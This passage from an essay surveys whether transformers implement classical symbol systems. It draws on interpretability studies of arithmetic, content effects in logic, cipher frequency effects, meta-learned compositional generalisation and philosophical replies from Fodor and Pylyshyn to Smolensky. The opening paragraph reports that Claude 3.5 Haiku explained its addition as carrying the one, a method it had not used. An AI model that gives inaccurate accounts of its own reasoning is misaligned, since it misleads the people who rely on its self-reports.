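Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a neater division of labour in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a stored fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as people do when they explain addition, but it had not used that method.

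The stored fact about 6 and 9 is more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. The same component is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. Replacing it with the component for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore has an operation on digits, implemented as a small table, that it can reuse whatever the numbers stand for.

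Other researchers describe a more orderly process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it, much like the small networks trained on clock arithmetic. *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module that finds several remainders of the sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 when dividing by 2, 4 when dividing by 5, and 4 when dividing by 10. A remainder for a larger divisor could then distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

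These accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be responding to a position on a circle that represents the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism. But adding by remainders is an algorithm, and it is exact with enough divisors, so a network that doesn't use the textbook method may still be using a rule.

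Failures on harder problems are better evidence of a shortcut. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to account for carries before it reaches the digits that cause them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models look only one digit ahead, a limit that a rule for carrying would not have. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether the hundreds digit should be 3 or 4 depends on the ones, which are two digits away. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for several, where carries are more complicated.

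### Believable conclusions and familiar text

Consider two arguments:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- Everything with wheels can fly. Trains have wheels. Therefore trains can fly.

The first argument is invalid but has a true conclusion, while the second is valid but has an absurd one. People often get such arguments wrong because they judge the conclusion instead of the form, which psychologists call a content effect. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show the same effect. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), later work extended the finding to several rules of propositional logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's instruction for "P and Q" would show no such effect, because it doesn't depend on what P and Q mean.

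The models in the 2022 experiments are now very old, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. A contest that year used 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A content effect of 5 therefore divides the accuracy by about 2.8. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that avoids the problem by having a language model translate each argument into logical formulas, which a conventional theorem prover checks. This is a sensible design, but the prover's success doesn't show whether the network can ignore content by itself.

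Rule-like behaviour also breaks down on rare material. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13 and from a shift of 12. It succeeded with the shift of 13 but answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" with the shift of 12.

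They ran 11 tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chosen to be hard enough for the models to make errors. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common case (%) | Accuracy, rare case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21 | 11 |
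| Translating into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42 | 23 |

Some of these effects are stronger evidence against an internal rule than others. Suppose a decoding mechanism adds 3 to the logit of the right word, while the model's knowledge of ordinary English adds 4 to the logit of a likelier one. The model will give the wrong word even though its decoding worked. A model could therefore have an intact rule and still make errors on improbable answers. The difference in performance between shifts of 13 and 12 is harder to explain this way, because the decoded sentence was the same. A mechanism with a variable for the size of the shift should handle both, so GPT-4 had probably learned something specific to 13.

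*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better than earlier models but showed the same patterns. That result is two years old, and GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on scrambled alphabets suggest that current models can handle unfamiliar material when they reason in writing. But frequency effects can only show up where a model makes mistakes, so we can't tell from a near-perfect score whether a single pass through the network is still biased.

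### Learning to combine words through practice

Both kinds of effect concern models trained on ordinary text, which rewards guessing from content. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried rewarding systematic combination directly. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small artificial languages. In one language, the words might work like this:

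- "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE
- "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" means RED RED RED
- "blicket" puts the word after it between two copies of the word before it, so "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN
- "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means BLUE RED

The network receives 14 examples and has to interpret new phrases, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. Word meanings change from one language to the next, so the network has to infer them from the examples. Its weights stay fixed during the test. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality.

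On a language that neither had seen before, 25 people gave the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the people were right 72.5 per cent of the time and the network 77.8 per cent. The most systematic version of the network made no errors when it gave its best answer instead of a random sample from its predictions. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

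The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one colour. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training at about the human rate. They acknowledged that the method doesn't generalise to kinds of language outside the training range. The network got everything wrong on one benchmark that required longer outputs than those in training.

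### Three replies

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the test languages were. They found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, apart from the choice of words and colours. In the worst case, the network got 41 per cent of answers right. It kept confusing a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice", although the examples were enough to tell them apart.

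Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a version of Lake and Baroni's network trained only on correct answers. They kept the original test language and examples but generated 100 new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25.

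One phrase had the form "A surround B after B thrice", where "surround" works like "blicket", "after" like "kiki" and "thrice" like "fep". The network interpreted it correctly for 46 per cent of assignments, or 64 per cent when the examples were shuffled. In the original order, accuracy was 62 per cent when B was green but 16 per cent when B was yellow. An operation over variables should work equally well for any colour, and the training had assigned the colours at random.

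Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times "thrice" repeats its word. The training languages had rules that produced two to eight colours, and the network couldn't learn to repeat a word nine times or produce it just once. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it didn't reliably learn to repeat a word four times, although its training included shorter and longer rules.

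The most detailed reply came in November 2026. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained Lake and Baroni's transformer and compared several kinds of novelty. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard validation questions | 95.2 |
| Familiar rule parts in a new pairing | 95 |
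| Phrases of eight words, the longest in training | 64.5 |
| Phrases of nine words | 16.3 |
| Both parts of a chain of rules, asked separately | 98.8 |
| The same chain, asked as a whole | 0 |

Rule f swaps what comes before and after it, and rule g keeps the order. The examples showed both rules and how to combine them in pairs. The network could then solve the inner part of an f–g–f chain, and it could apply the outer rule when given the inner result, but it never solved the whole chain. In about 80 per cent of cases, it answered as though all three rules were f, a chain it could solve perfectly.

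Lake and Baroni's caveat about unfamiliar languages doesn't cover this failure, since both the rules and the length of the phrase were within the training range. The network got at least 89.9 per cent of new phrases right when the examples had shown f and g paired in the same way, so it can apply one rule to the result of another. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it puts new words into familiar structures rather than applying the rules systematically. It can therefore nest rules in familiar patterns and still lack the systematic composition that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Nobody knows how people would do on these chains.

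The three replies show that this training method doesn't produce reliable composition. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which are thousands of times bigger and are trained on far more varied material.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that even a network that made no errors would not explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained, which is why no one can think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John. Symbols may not explain this either. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) recount an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who described a symbolic machine programmed to write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a machine needs an extra restriction, whereas an ordinary symbol system is systematic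 by default. This is a fair reply, but it implies that symbol systems and networks differ in how simply they can be systematic, not in whether they can be.

### Rules with competitors

Comparison with people complicates the critics' case, because people also show content effects and missed almost a fifth of the answers in Lake and Baroni's experiment. Linguists and psychologists usually explain such lapses by distinguishing competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and bias. The same distinction could apply to a network.

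There is some direct evidence from logical reasoning of general mechanisms that other processes interfere with. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes a circuit of this kind and reports that other attention heads, which encode beliefs, can contaminate it. The model that follows chains of variables is a similar case, because its early shortcut can override a general method that works. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that sophisticated mechanisms typically coexist with crude heuristics in the same model.

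This defence needs evidence for each case, or it could excuse any failure. Someone who blames a competing mechanism should be able to remove it and show that the errors disappear. For the content effect, the test would be to disable the belief heads and check that the model then judges arguments about trains and roses equally well. Nobody has identified a competing mechanism that explains why Lake and Baroni's network does badly with yellow or fails on f–g–f chains. The defence also doesn't apply where the rule-like mechanism is inexact, as with the traces of token identity in Llama 3's role codes.

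### From small circuits to long proofs

Researchers have found most symbol-like mechanisms in small or open models doing very simple tasks. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and Ameisen and colleagues developed their methods on an 18-layer model before applying them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The strongest systems of late 2026 prove new theorems and write large programs, but little published work shows whether induction heads, binding tags or role codes contribute to these abilities.

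If each of 1,000 steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole sequence would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Systems that complete long proofs must therefore make far fewer errors per step, or catch and repair the ones they make. Larger models might do this with more exact internal mechanisms. They can also write down intermediate results, run code and use proof checkers, all of which would help even if each pass through the network still relied on a bag of heuristics.

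Researchers could test whether a strong model relies on the heads that bind names to values by disabling those heads while it writes a long program. If it does, it should start to confuse its variables while its grammar and knowledge of the programming language stay intact.

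## The case that transformers implement classical symbol systems

A computer with faulty memory is still a computer, and a network that breaks a rule now and then could still be running on symbols. Implementationalism, the view that networks match our symbolic abilities by realising a classical symbol system, goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper. Their argument is a dilemma:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
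2. A network either has representations with reusable parts, and processes that respond to how those parts are arranged, or it lacks them.
3. If it lacks them, someone could just as easily wire it to have one thought without the other. It then doesn't explain why people have both.
4. If it has them, it is a Classical system made of network units. The symbol system explains the thinking, and the network only explains how to build the symbol system.
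5. Networks therefore either fail to explain systematic thought or implement a Classical architecture.

According to Wu and colleagues, Marcus similarly holds that if a network behaved systematically, it would merely be implementing a classical architecture with explicit variable binding.

Trained transformers bear most directly on the fourth step, which assumes that any network with reusable parts has Classical ones. But a network might be able to recover and recombine parts from a representation that doesn't literally contain them.

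### What implementation requires

In a Classical system, the parts of an expression are present whenever the expression is. A code can carry information about parts without meeting this condition. Suppose we number the words *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* 1, 2 and 3, and encode a sentence by using its words' numbers, in order, as the exponents of 2, 3 and 5. "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "dogs chase cats" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Anyone can recover the words by factoring, but 2,250 doesn't contain *dogs* the way the written sentence does. A process would have to recover that word before it could use it.

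The system's operations must also be triggered by how the parts are arranged, as with an instruction that writes P whenever "P and Q" appears. The mapping between network and symbol system must hold under intervention. If a researcher changes the vector that supposedly stands for P, the network should behave as the symbol system would if P were changed. The mapping must also be simple enough to predict new cases, because an unrestricted mapping can match almost any algorithm to any network.

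*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* lists 13 properties of symbolic computation. For example, a process can move or copy a part as a single unit, a part can contain another part of the same type, and the system processes a whole by processing its parts and combining the results. A network could have some of these properties without the others.

### Four mechanisms against the conditions

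Induction heads meet the requirement about parts almost automatically, because every token keeps its own vector. They also respond to how tokens are arranged, since they select a token based on what came before it. The evidence from interventions for the mapping is weaker, because exact matching accounts for only part of an induction head's contribution to prediction. More importantly, an induction head reads from a list and never builds an expression, so it implements at most one instruction of a symbol system.

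The role codes in Llama 3 hold up in intervention experiments, but it is unclear whether they are parts of a larger structure. They could instead be labels that each stand for a whole rule and have no parts.

Binding tags come closest to meeting all the conditions. Each person and city has a separate vector, and swapping tags changes the pairing as it would with pointers. However, mixtures of two tags also worked, which a discrete pointer would not allow. The experiments also did not show a bound pair acting as a filler in a larger structure.

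Role–filler codes are the hardest to judge. The code for "cats chase dogs" needn't contain either noun's vector as a separate piece, but one multiplication recovers either noun. On a strict reading, the nouns are as absent as they are from 2,250, which has to be factored to recover them. On a looser reading, a part is present if the same fixed operation retrieves it from every whole. The looser reading seems reasonable for a transformer, because its heads already multiply the stream by a matrix and could retrieve a noun without an extra step. Fodor and Pylyshyn also require the parts to cause the behaviour, and the edits to GPT-OSS suggest that they do. But nobody has traced which components read these codes, so the evidence that the operations are Classical is weaker than the evidence that the representations have structure.

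### The argument from vindication

Yang and colleagues argue that Llama 3 provides evidence in favour of symbols, even though neural networks were supposed to show that intelligence could do without them. In their account, the model develops symbols during training without having them built in, and fails at abstract reasoning when researchers remove them. They write that their results can be seen as "a vindication of longstanding claims" that human cognition needs some form of symbol processing, innate or learned, and they cite Fodor and Pylyshyn. They also think the results count against the claim, which they attribute to Marcus among others, that networks need innate symbol mechanisms to reason abstractly.

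The ablations show that Llama 3 needs certain heads for one task, but they don't show that every reasoner needs symbols. Li and Webb's networks without attention learned the same kind of task, and it is unclear whether those networks used a symbolic method. Yang and colleagues suggest that the traces of token identity in Llama 3's role codes might explain content effects in language models, and that the human brain may also process symbols approximately. If so, the results would support limitivism better than the claim that either the model or the brain is Classical.

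Marcus had already answered the objection that learned symbols don't count. Around 2022, he replied in the magazine Noema to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who had argued that systems might learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus argued that how a system develops is a separate question from how it then operates, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By a hybrid he means any system that uses both neural networks and symbols.

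This seems right, because if two machines run the same program, it doesn't matter that an engineer wrote one copy and training produced the other. But the point applies only to systems that do manipulate symbols, and Marcus doubted that the networks of the time did. He distinguished systems with symbol manipulation built in, systems that can acquire it, and systems that can't acquire all of it even with adequate training. He placed current deep learning in the last group, partly because Google's Minerva model struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. The binding experiments suggest that transformers can acquire at least some of the mechanisms needed for symbol manipulation.

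### A transformer that runs symbolic rules exactly

Researchers can also start with a symbolic program and turn it into a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, by Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, describes a network built this way. It does its task perfectly, and its builders know what every connection is for.

The program is a production system, which several leading theories of human cognition use. Each rule checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, writes new values into variables. A compiler translates the rules into weights, and each layer carries out one rule. Every variable has its own subspace in the residual stream. The match between queries and keys tests the rule's condition, and the value vectors carry out its action. The network has no MLP layers because its task only requires copying symbols. Each query attends to exactly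 one position.

In one version of the task, the network sees a complete example and then a new string to transform in the same way:

B C V D E → D E V B C

F G V J K L → ?

The answer is J K L V F G, because the strings on either side of V swap places. The network first labels each symbol with its field, the part of the pattern it belongs to. V appears in both inputs, so it marks a boundary. B C and D E move as blocks in the example, so they are fields 1 and 2. By comparison with the example, F G must be a new value for field 1 and J K L a new value for field 2.

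The network needs two operations to write the answer. The first continues the current field, as an induction head does, so that K follows J and L follows K. The second starts the next field by checking which field comes next in the example's answer and then finding that field's new value. For example, after writing J K L V, the network has to continue with F, but an induction head would predict J because J followed V the last time V appeared.

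According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, this task involves 11 of the 13 properties of symbolic computation, all except recursion and the combination of several templates. But the programming language is much more general than the task. It is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a computer could perform with enough time and memory.

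The construction shows that a transformer, at least one with a slightly modified design, can process symbols, but not that trained transformers work this way. Smolensky and colleagues say that their work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn, and that it would vindicate symbolic theory only to the extent that the same mechanisms are found in trained models. Turing-completeness adds little evidence, since a system that can run any program could also be running a collection of heuristics. Trained models also had only varying success on these template tasks, whereas the compiled network makes no errors.

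The program gives researchers a precise hypothesis to test. If a trained model uses the same method, swapping the field labels on F G and J K L should make it output F G V J K L.

A transformer's systematicity depends on training in a way that a Classical machine's does not. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the architecture itself to explain why thought is systematic, but a transformer's architecture allows systematic processing without guaranteeing it. In Li and Webb's experiments, the same 12-layer design developed a general signal for the rule or almost none, depending on the training data. An implementationalist could reply that the relevant architecture is the trained network, with its weights fixed. That is a fair answer about how the network thinks now, but an explanation of why it came to think systematically would still have to include the data.

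### Lists and trees

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers have the wrong format for processing language the way people do. A format is how a representation is organised, regardless of what it represents. Klein defines a format by the operations it allows and what those operations leave unchanged. For example, a list has an order, which a set lacks, and a tree or a graph has more structure than a list. Following Chomsky's work in the 1950s, Klein holds that syntax needs more structure than a list has.

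The argument rests on a property of models that can't attend to later tokens. Let X be a text, X[n] its first n tokens, and T(X) the vectors that the model computes for it. Then, apart from small differences in practice,

T(X[n]) = T(X)[n]

which means that later tokens never change the vectors of earlier ones. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but its vector is the same in both sentences. To build a tree, a model would have to attach later information to earlier words, which this property seems to prevent. Klein concludes that the format is at most linear, like a list.

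Models such as BERT can revise the vectors of earlier words, but they treat the vectors as an unordered collection apart from the position information in their input. Klein sees no reason to think they work very differently from other transformers. This part of the argument is weaker because the property above doesn't hold for BERT.

Klein also concedes that the main argument isn't conclusive, because each later vector could carry the whole structure built so far. Klein sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, but McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that something like it happens, since each vector in GPT-OSS appears to combine its own token with the ones before it.

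One could object that such vectors only represent a tree, much as a photograph of a graph shows its links without letting a program follow them. By Klein's own definition, though, the operations decide the matter. In one of Klein's examples, a program builds a graph out of simple lookup tables, and the result counts as a graph because the program's procedures keep the links in order. The hand-built transformer seems to pass the same test. Its vectors form a list, but their labels divide the list into nested parts, and its operations follow the labels. Whether trained transformers are equally consistent is an empirical question, which McCoy and colleagues' equation can't answer. (Klein released the paper as an unfinished draft, but stands by the general argument.)

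### Brains, association and variable binding

The language of thought hypothesis holds that at least some thinking uses mental representations with a language-like structure. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini calls a version of the hypothesis Classical if its representations and computations are digital, like those of an ordinary computer. Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules out the Classical version, and that the evidence supports a nonclassical one, in which brains represent some things in a language-like way but process them with nondigital computations that depend on much more than syntax.

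This is an argument about brains, so it can't show that transformers aren't Classical. But if Piccinini is right, a truly Classical circuit would be a way in which Llama 3 differs from people, which threatens the claim that Llama 3 vindicates a Classical theory of human thought. Piccinini's distinction also weakens the fourth step of the dilemma, because a language of thought could have reusable parts without being Classical. Although transformers run on digital chips, the distinction also depends on the architecture that processes the representations. At that level, binding tags that still work when mixed, and role codes that retain traces of the tokens, fit the nonclassical description better.

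In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They support this with Klein's work and evidence that transformers don't use variable binding.

That evidence comes from a revised paper. *Do Transformers use variable binding?* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2022) originally reported that two BERT-type models could copy strings made of new letters but completely failed to classify them. Gröndahl and Asokan withdrew the paper within a month because of an error in their code. The 2023 version, which Gottlieb and colleagues cite, used T5, another transformer from Google.

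In the easier test, T5 learned a task with one set of letters and then had to do it with another. In the harder test, the training data contained a shortcut. For example, all the palindromes used letters from the first set, and all the other strings used letters from the second. The test strings reversed this. T5's accuracy was:

| Task | New letters | Sets reversed | Sets reversed, after about 10% counterexamples in training |
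|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or reversing a string | 0.97–1.00 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Telling copies from reversals | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognising palindromes | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Finding repeated letters | 0.96–1.00 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.10–0.30 |

Guessing would have got about half the classification problems right, so scores near zero show that T5 was relying on which set the letters came from. It learned this solution when a more general one also fitted the training data, but most of the other results show that it could learn more general solutions too. Its failure to find repeated letters even with counterexamples is harder to explain by ambiguous training data.

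Gröndahl and Asokan say that whether transformers internalise symbolic rules "remains open", so they don't rule out binding. They point out that T5 might have succeeded on new letters by comparing embeddings entry by entry. They also propose that a transformer together with its input and output text is a symbolic system, with the text as its memory. This could explain why T5 did better at writing out a string than at giving a single verdict.

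Experiments inside models give better evidence on whether transformers bind variables. Feng and Steinhardt changed a model's answers about who lived where by swapping internal tags, and Wu and colleagues changed a variable's name separately from its value. Wu and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Davies and colleagues, which traced variable binding in LLaMA 13B to nine attention heads and one MLP that served several arithmetic tasks. The general claim that transformers don't use variable binding is therefore wrong, although their binding may be imperfect.

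Gottlieb and colleagues base their main argument on behaviour instead. They hold that a transition between thoughts is associative if it can be changed directly only by something like conditioning, and not by giving reasons. Further training weakens or penalises a model's associations, much as conditioning does in animals. A model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so on their account it can't acquire a new belief then, even if the user seems to be giving it reasons. They grant that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association, especially if it involves rules.

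The binding results make that concession more important. A model builds its bindings in the residual stream while it reads, so a test that looks for changes in the weights will miss them. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a view on which structured representations aren't enough for inference, because one thought could still trigger the next by association, regardless of its structure. Implementationalists should accept this point, but swapping tags addresses it, because the swap changes only the structure and the answer changes with it.

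### Footprints or the bear

*Properties of LoTs* (McGrath, Russin and colleagues, 2023) argues that what we could conclude from finding discrete parts and filler-independent roles in a transformer depends on how these properties relate to a language of thought. They could be diagnostic, meaning that they are evidence of a language of thought, as footprints are evidence of a bear. Or they could be constitutive, meaning that having them is what it is to have a language of thought.

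If the properties constitute a language of thought, a transformer with all of them would implement one, whatever else went on inside it, and a transformer with half of them would be a partial case. Implementationalists could then argue their case one property at a time.

If the properties are diagnostic, they are evidence of some underlying mechanism that makes them occur together. But people and transformers could have similar properties for different reasons, so a transformer with every property on the list could still be an alternative to a language of thought. To show that it implemented a language of thought, researchers would also have to find the mechanism.

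The diagnostic reading also implies that these properties should tend to appear together, because they would have a common cause. In the networks studied so far, some often appear without the others. Induction heads copy arbitrary tokens without abstract roles, and Lake and Baroni's network could put new words into familiar structures but failed on a new chain of familiar rules. A better test would compare many models. If a single mechanism produces these properties, models that bind more precisely should also have more reusable roles and handle nested structures better.

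## Approximate symbols: the hybrid and eliminative readings

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that symbolic theories can explain most of what a network does without being literally true of it. Newton's laws describe a thrown ball in much the same way. The ball follows them almost exactly, although according to quantum theory nothing in it has an exact position and speed. This view of networks is called limitivism, and it holds that a network can be close to a symbol system without implementing one.

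### Between implementation and coincidence

In his reply to the comments published with the article, Smolensky describes three ways a low-level account of a system can relate to a higher-level one. The first is implementation, in which the higher-level account is complete and exact. For example, anyone who knows the programming language Lisp can predict what a Lisp program will do without knowing anything about the chip it runs on. The second is the eliminativist position, in which the two accounts have no systematic relation, so any resemblance is accidental and the higher-level account explains nothing. The third is refinement, in which the low-level laws imply that the higher-level laws hold approximately under certain conditions.

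Attention gives a simple example of refinement. Suppose a head has to fetch one item out of ten, and the matching item scores β while the other nine score 0. The weight on the matching item is e^β/(e^β + 9):

| β | Weight on the matching item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.9996 |

The rule "fetch the matching item" becomes more accurate as β grows but is never exact. The equation also predicts that the rule fails when there are too many other items.

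Some commentators found this middle position hard to place. David Touretzky read the article as eliminativism, while Stephen Hanson read it as a strong form of implementationalism. The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton raised a better objection. They argued that people usually fall short of ideals, so a brain could really contain a symbol system even if only an idealised description of it is exact.

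A limitivist could answer that it matters whether a system corrects small errors. The voltages in a digital chip also vary, but the chip pushes them back to one of two levels at every step, so the errors don't build up. A network that did something similar could reasonably be called an imperfect implementation. The binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt studied don't seem to work this way, because mixtures of two tags also worked.

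### An idealised code and a noisy one

McCoy and colleagues argue for limitivism in two steps. First, they point out that their edits to role–filler codes in GPT-OSS usually worked but sometimes failed, as we would expect if the model were only approximately symbolic. But the model also makes mistakes on unedited inputs, so the failed edits could make it seem further from a symbol system than it is.

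Second, decoders reconstructed complex sentences more accurately from the equation's idealised vectors (0.96 at the middle layer of GPT-OSS) than from the model's own vectors (0.71).

Removing noise can have the same effect even where there is no symbolic structure. Suppose a network stores a single yes or no as 1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A decoder that looks only at the sign will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If we idealise the code by replacing each noisy number with the average for its answer, the decoder will always be right, even though a single yes or no has no roles or fillers.

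The improvement from 0.71 to 0.96 is therefore weak evidence for symbols by itself. The better evidence is that such a restrictive equation can approximate the vectors at all. In the experiments with lists of nouns, the researchers also used the preceding word as each noun's role. There were 301 of these roles, compared with 12 bidirectional ones, and they contain enough information to rebuild the list, but the decoders still did substantially worse with them. A complete description of the input is evidently not enough if it has the wrong form.

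A direct test would remove noise from the model's vectors without using roles and fillers, for example by keeping only the main directions along which the vectors vary. If the decoders then scored about 0.96, noise removal would be enough to explain the higher score. If they stayed near 0.71, the role–filler form would probably explain part of the improvement, although the equation would still have the advantage of starting from a complete list of the words. The argument for limitivism doesn't use such a comparison.

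The model computes the same vector every time it reads the same sentence, so the deviations are "noise" only in the sense that they hinder a decoder whose one job is to write out the words. They might carry other information, such as how plausible the sentence is. McCoy and colleagues suspect that some deviations are useful, perhaps because they let a network combine exact composition with fuzzier statistical knowledge. If the deviations were useless, an implementationalist could say that the network is a noisy symbol system.

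### Near-discrete parts of a graded system

Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that language models combine symbolic and continuous processing because language itself is partly symbolic and partly continuous. For example, "A student are crossing the street" is wrong, but "a group of students" can take "is" or "are", and there is no firm rule for when to use "fast" and when to use "swift".

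Networks can handle both graded and near-discrete behaviour because their components are non-linear. Boleda's example is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). As x goes from −1 to 1, the output rises steadily from 0.27 to 0.73. As x goes from 6 to 8, it barely changes, from 0.998 to 0.9997.

Boleda counts processing as near-discrete when a small part of a network has a causal role in handling a single piece of linguistic information, in a way that people can interpret. Her examples include:

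- a neuron in an older translation network. Changing its activity at "supported" changed the French verb from the past tense (*a appuyé*) to the present (*appuie*).
- a head in BERT that links possessives to their nouns. In "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", it attends sharply from "its" to "plant", skipping the five tokens in between.
- the heads in GPT-2 that solve indirect object identification. Some detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the name that is left.

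She acknowledges that networks also spread information widely. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. About 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small do several unrelated jobs. She puts more weight on the other 10 per cent. A network could save space by spreading everything out, so training must have favoured some specialisation.

The examples are good evidence of specialisation, which is different from discreteness. A neuron that gradually shifted a translation from past to present tense would meet Boleda's definition, which she admits is fuzzy, but a code spread over a thousand neurons could fail it even if the code had only two states. The only evidence for the BERT head is its attention pattern, which doesn't show that the head plays a causal role. The name-copying circuit is less rule-like than it looks. According to Griffiths and colleagues,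 it breaks when the wording of the sentence changes slightly, although its components appear in other tasks.

### Symbols in the problem rather than the mechanism

People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences that nobody has said before, and learn from few examples. For decades, cognitive scientists took these abilities as evidence that the mind uses symbols, since neural networks seemed to lack these abilities. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks have undermined this inference. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67 per cent of sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

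They still give symbols an important place, which they explain using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level specifies the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. A child who carries the one and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines a rough estimate with a fact about last digits, solve the same computational problem with different algorithms. Arithmetic explains why 95 is the right answer, but not how either of them reached it.

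On this view, grammar, logic and programming languages describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, and networks approximate the solutions by other means. Symbolic systems also produced much of the training data, including computer code and mathematics. Griffiths and colleagues consider training on such data critical, so symbols help explain what networks can do even if the networks contain none.

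The argument leaves open a question central to interpretability, which is whether the network has learned to use symbols internally. If it has, it is not a counterexample to the inference from symbolic behavior to internal symbols. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, and McCoy, a coauthor, has since found symbol-like structure in several networks. The counterexample weakens as that structure gets closer to a real symbol system.

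The old inference might also still hold for human learners. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that models are much less impressive when trained on only as much language as children need, an estimated 10 to 100 million words.

Goodale and Mascarenhas want to explain systematic thought, not just systematic behaviour. They argue that a theory can capture the pattern in what people are able to think only if it analyses sentences symbolically. Griffiths and colleagues could accept this at the computational level. The two groups would then disagree only about whether the mechanism must also contain symbols.

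### Gas laws and their exceptions

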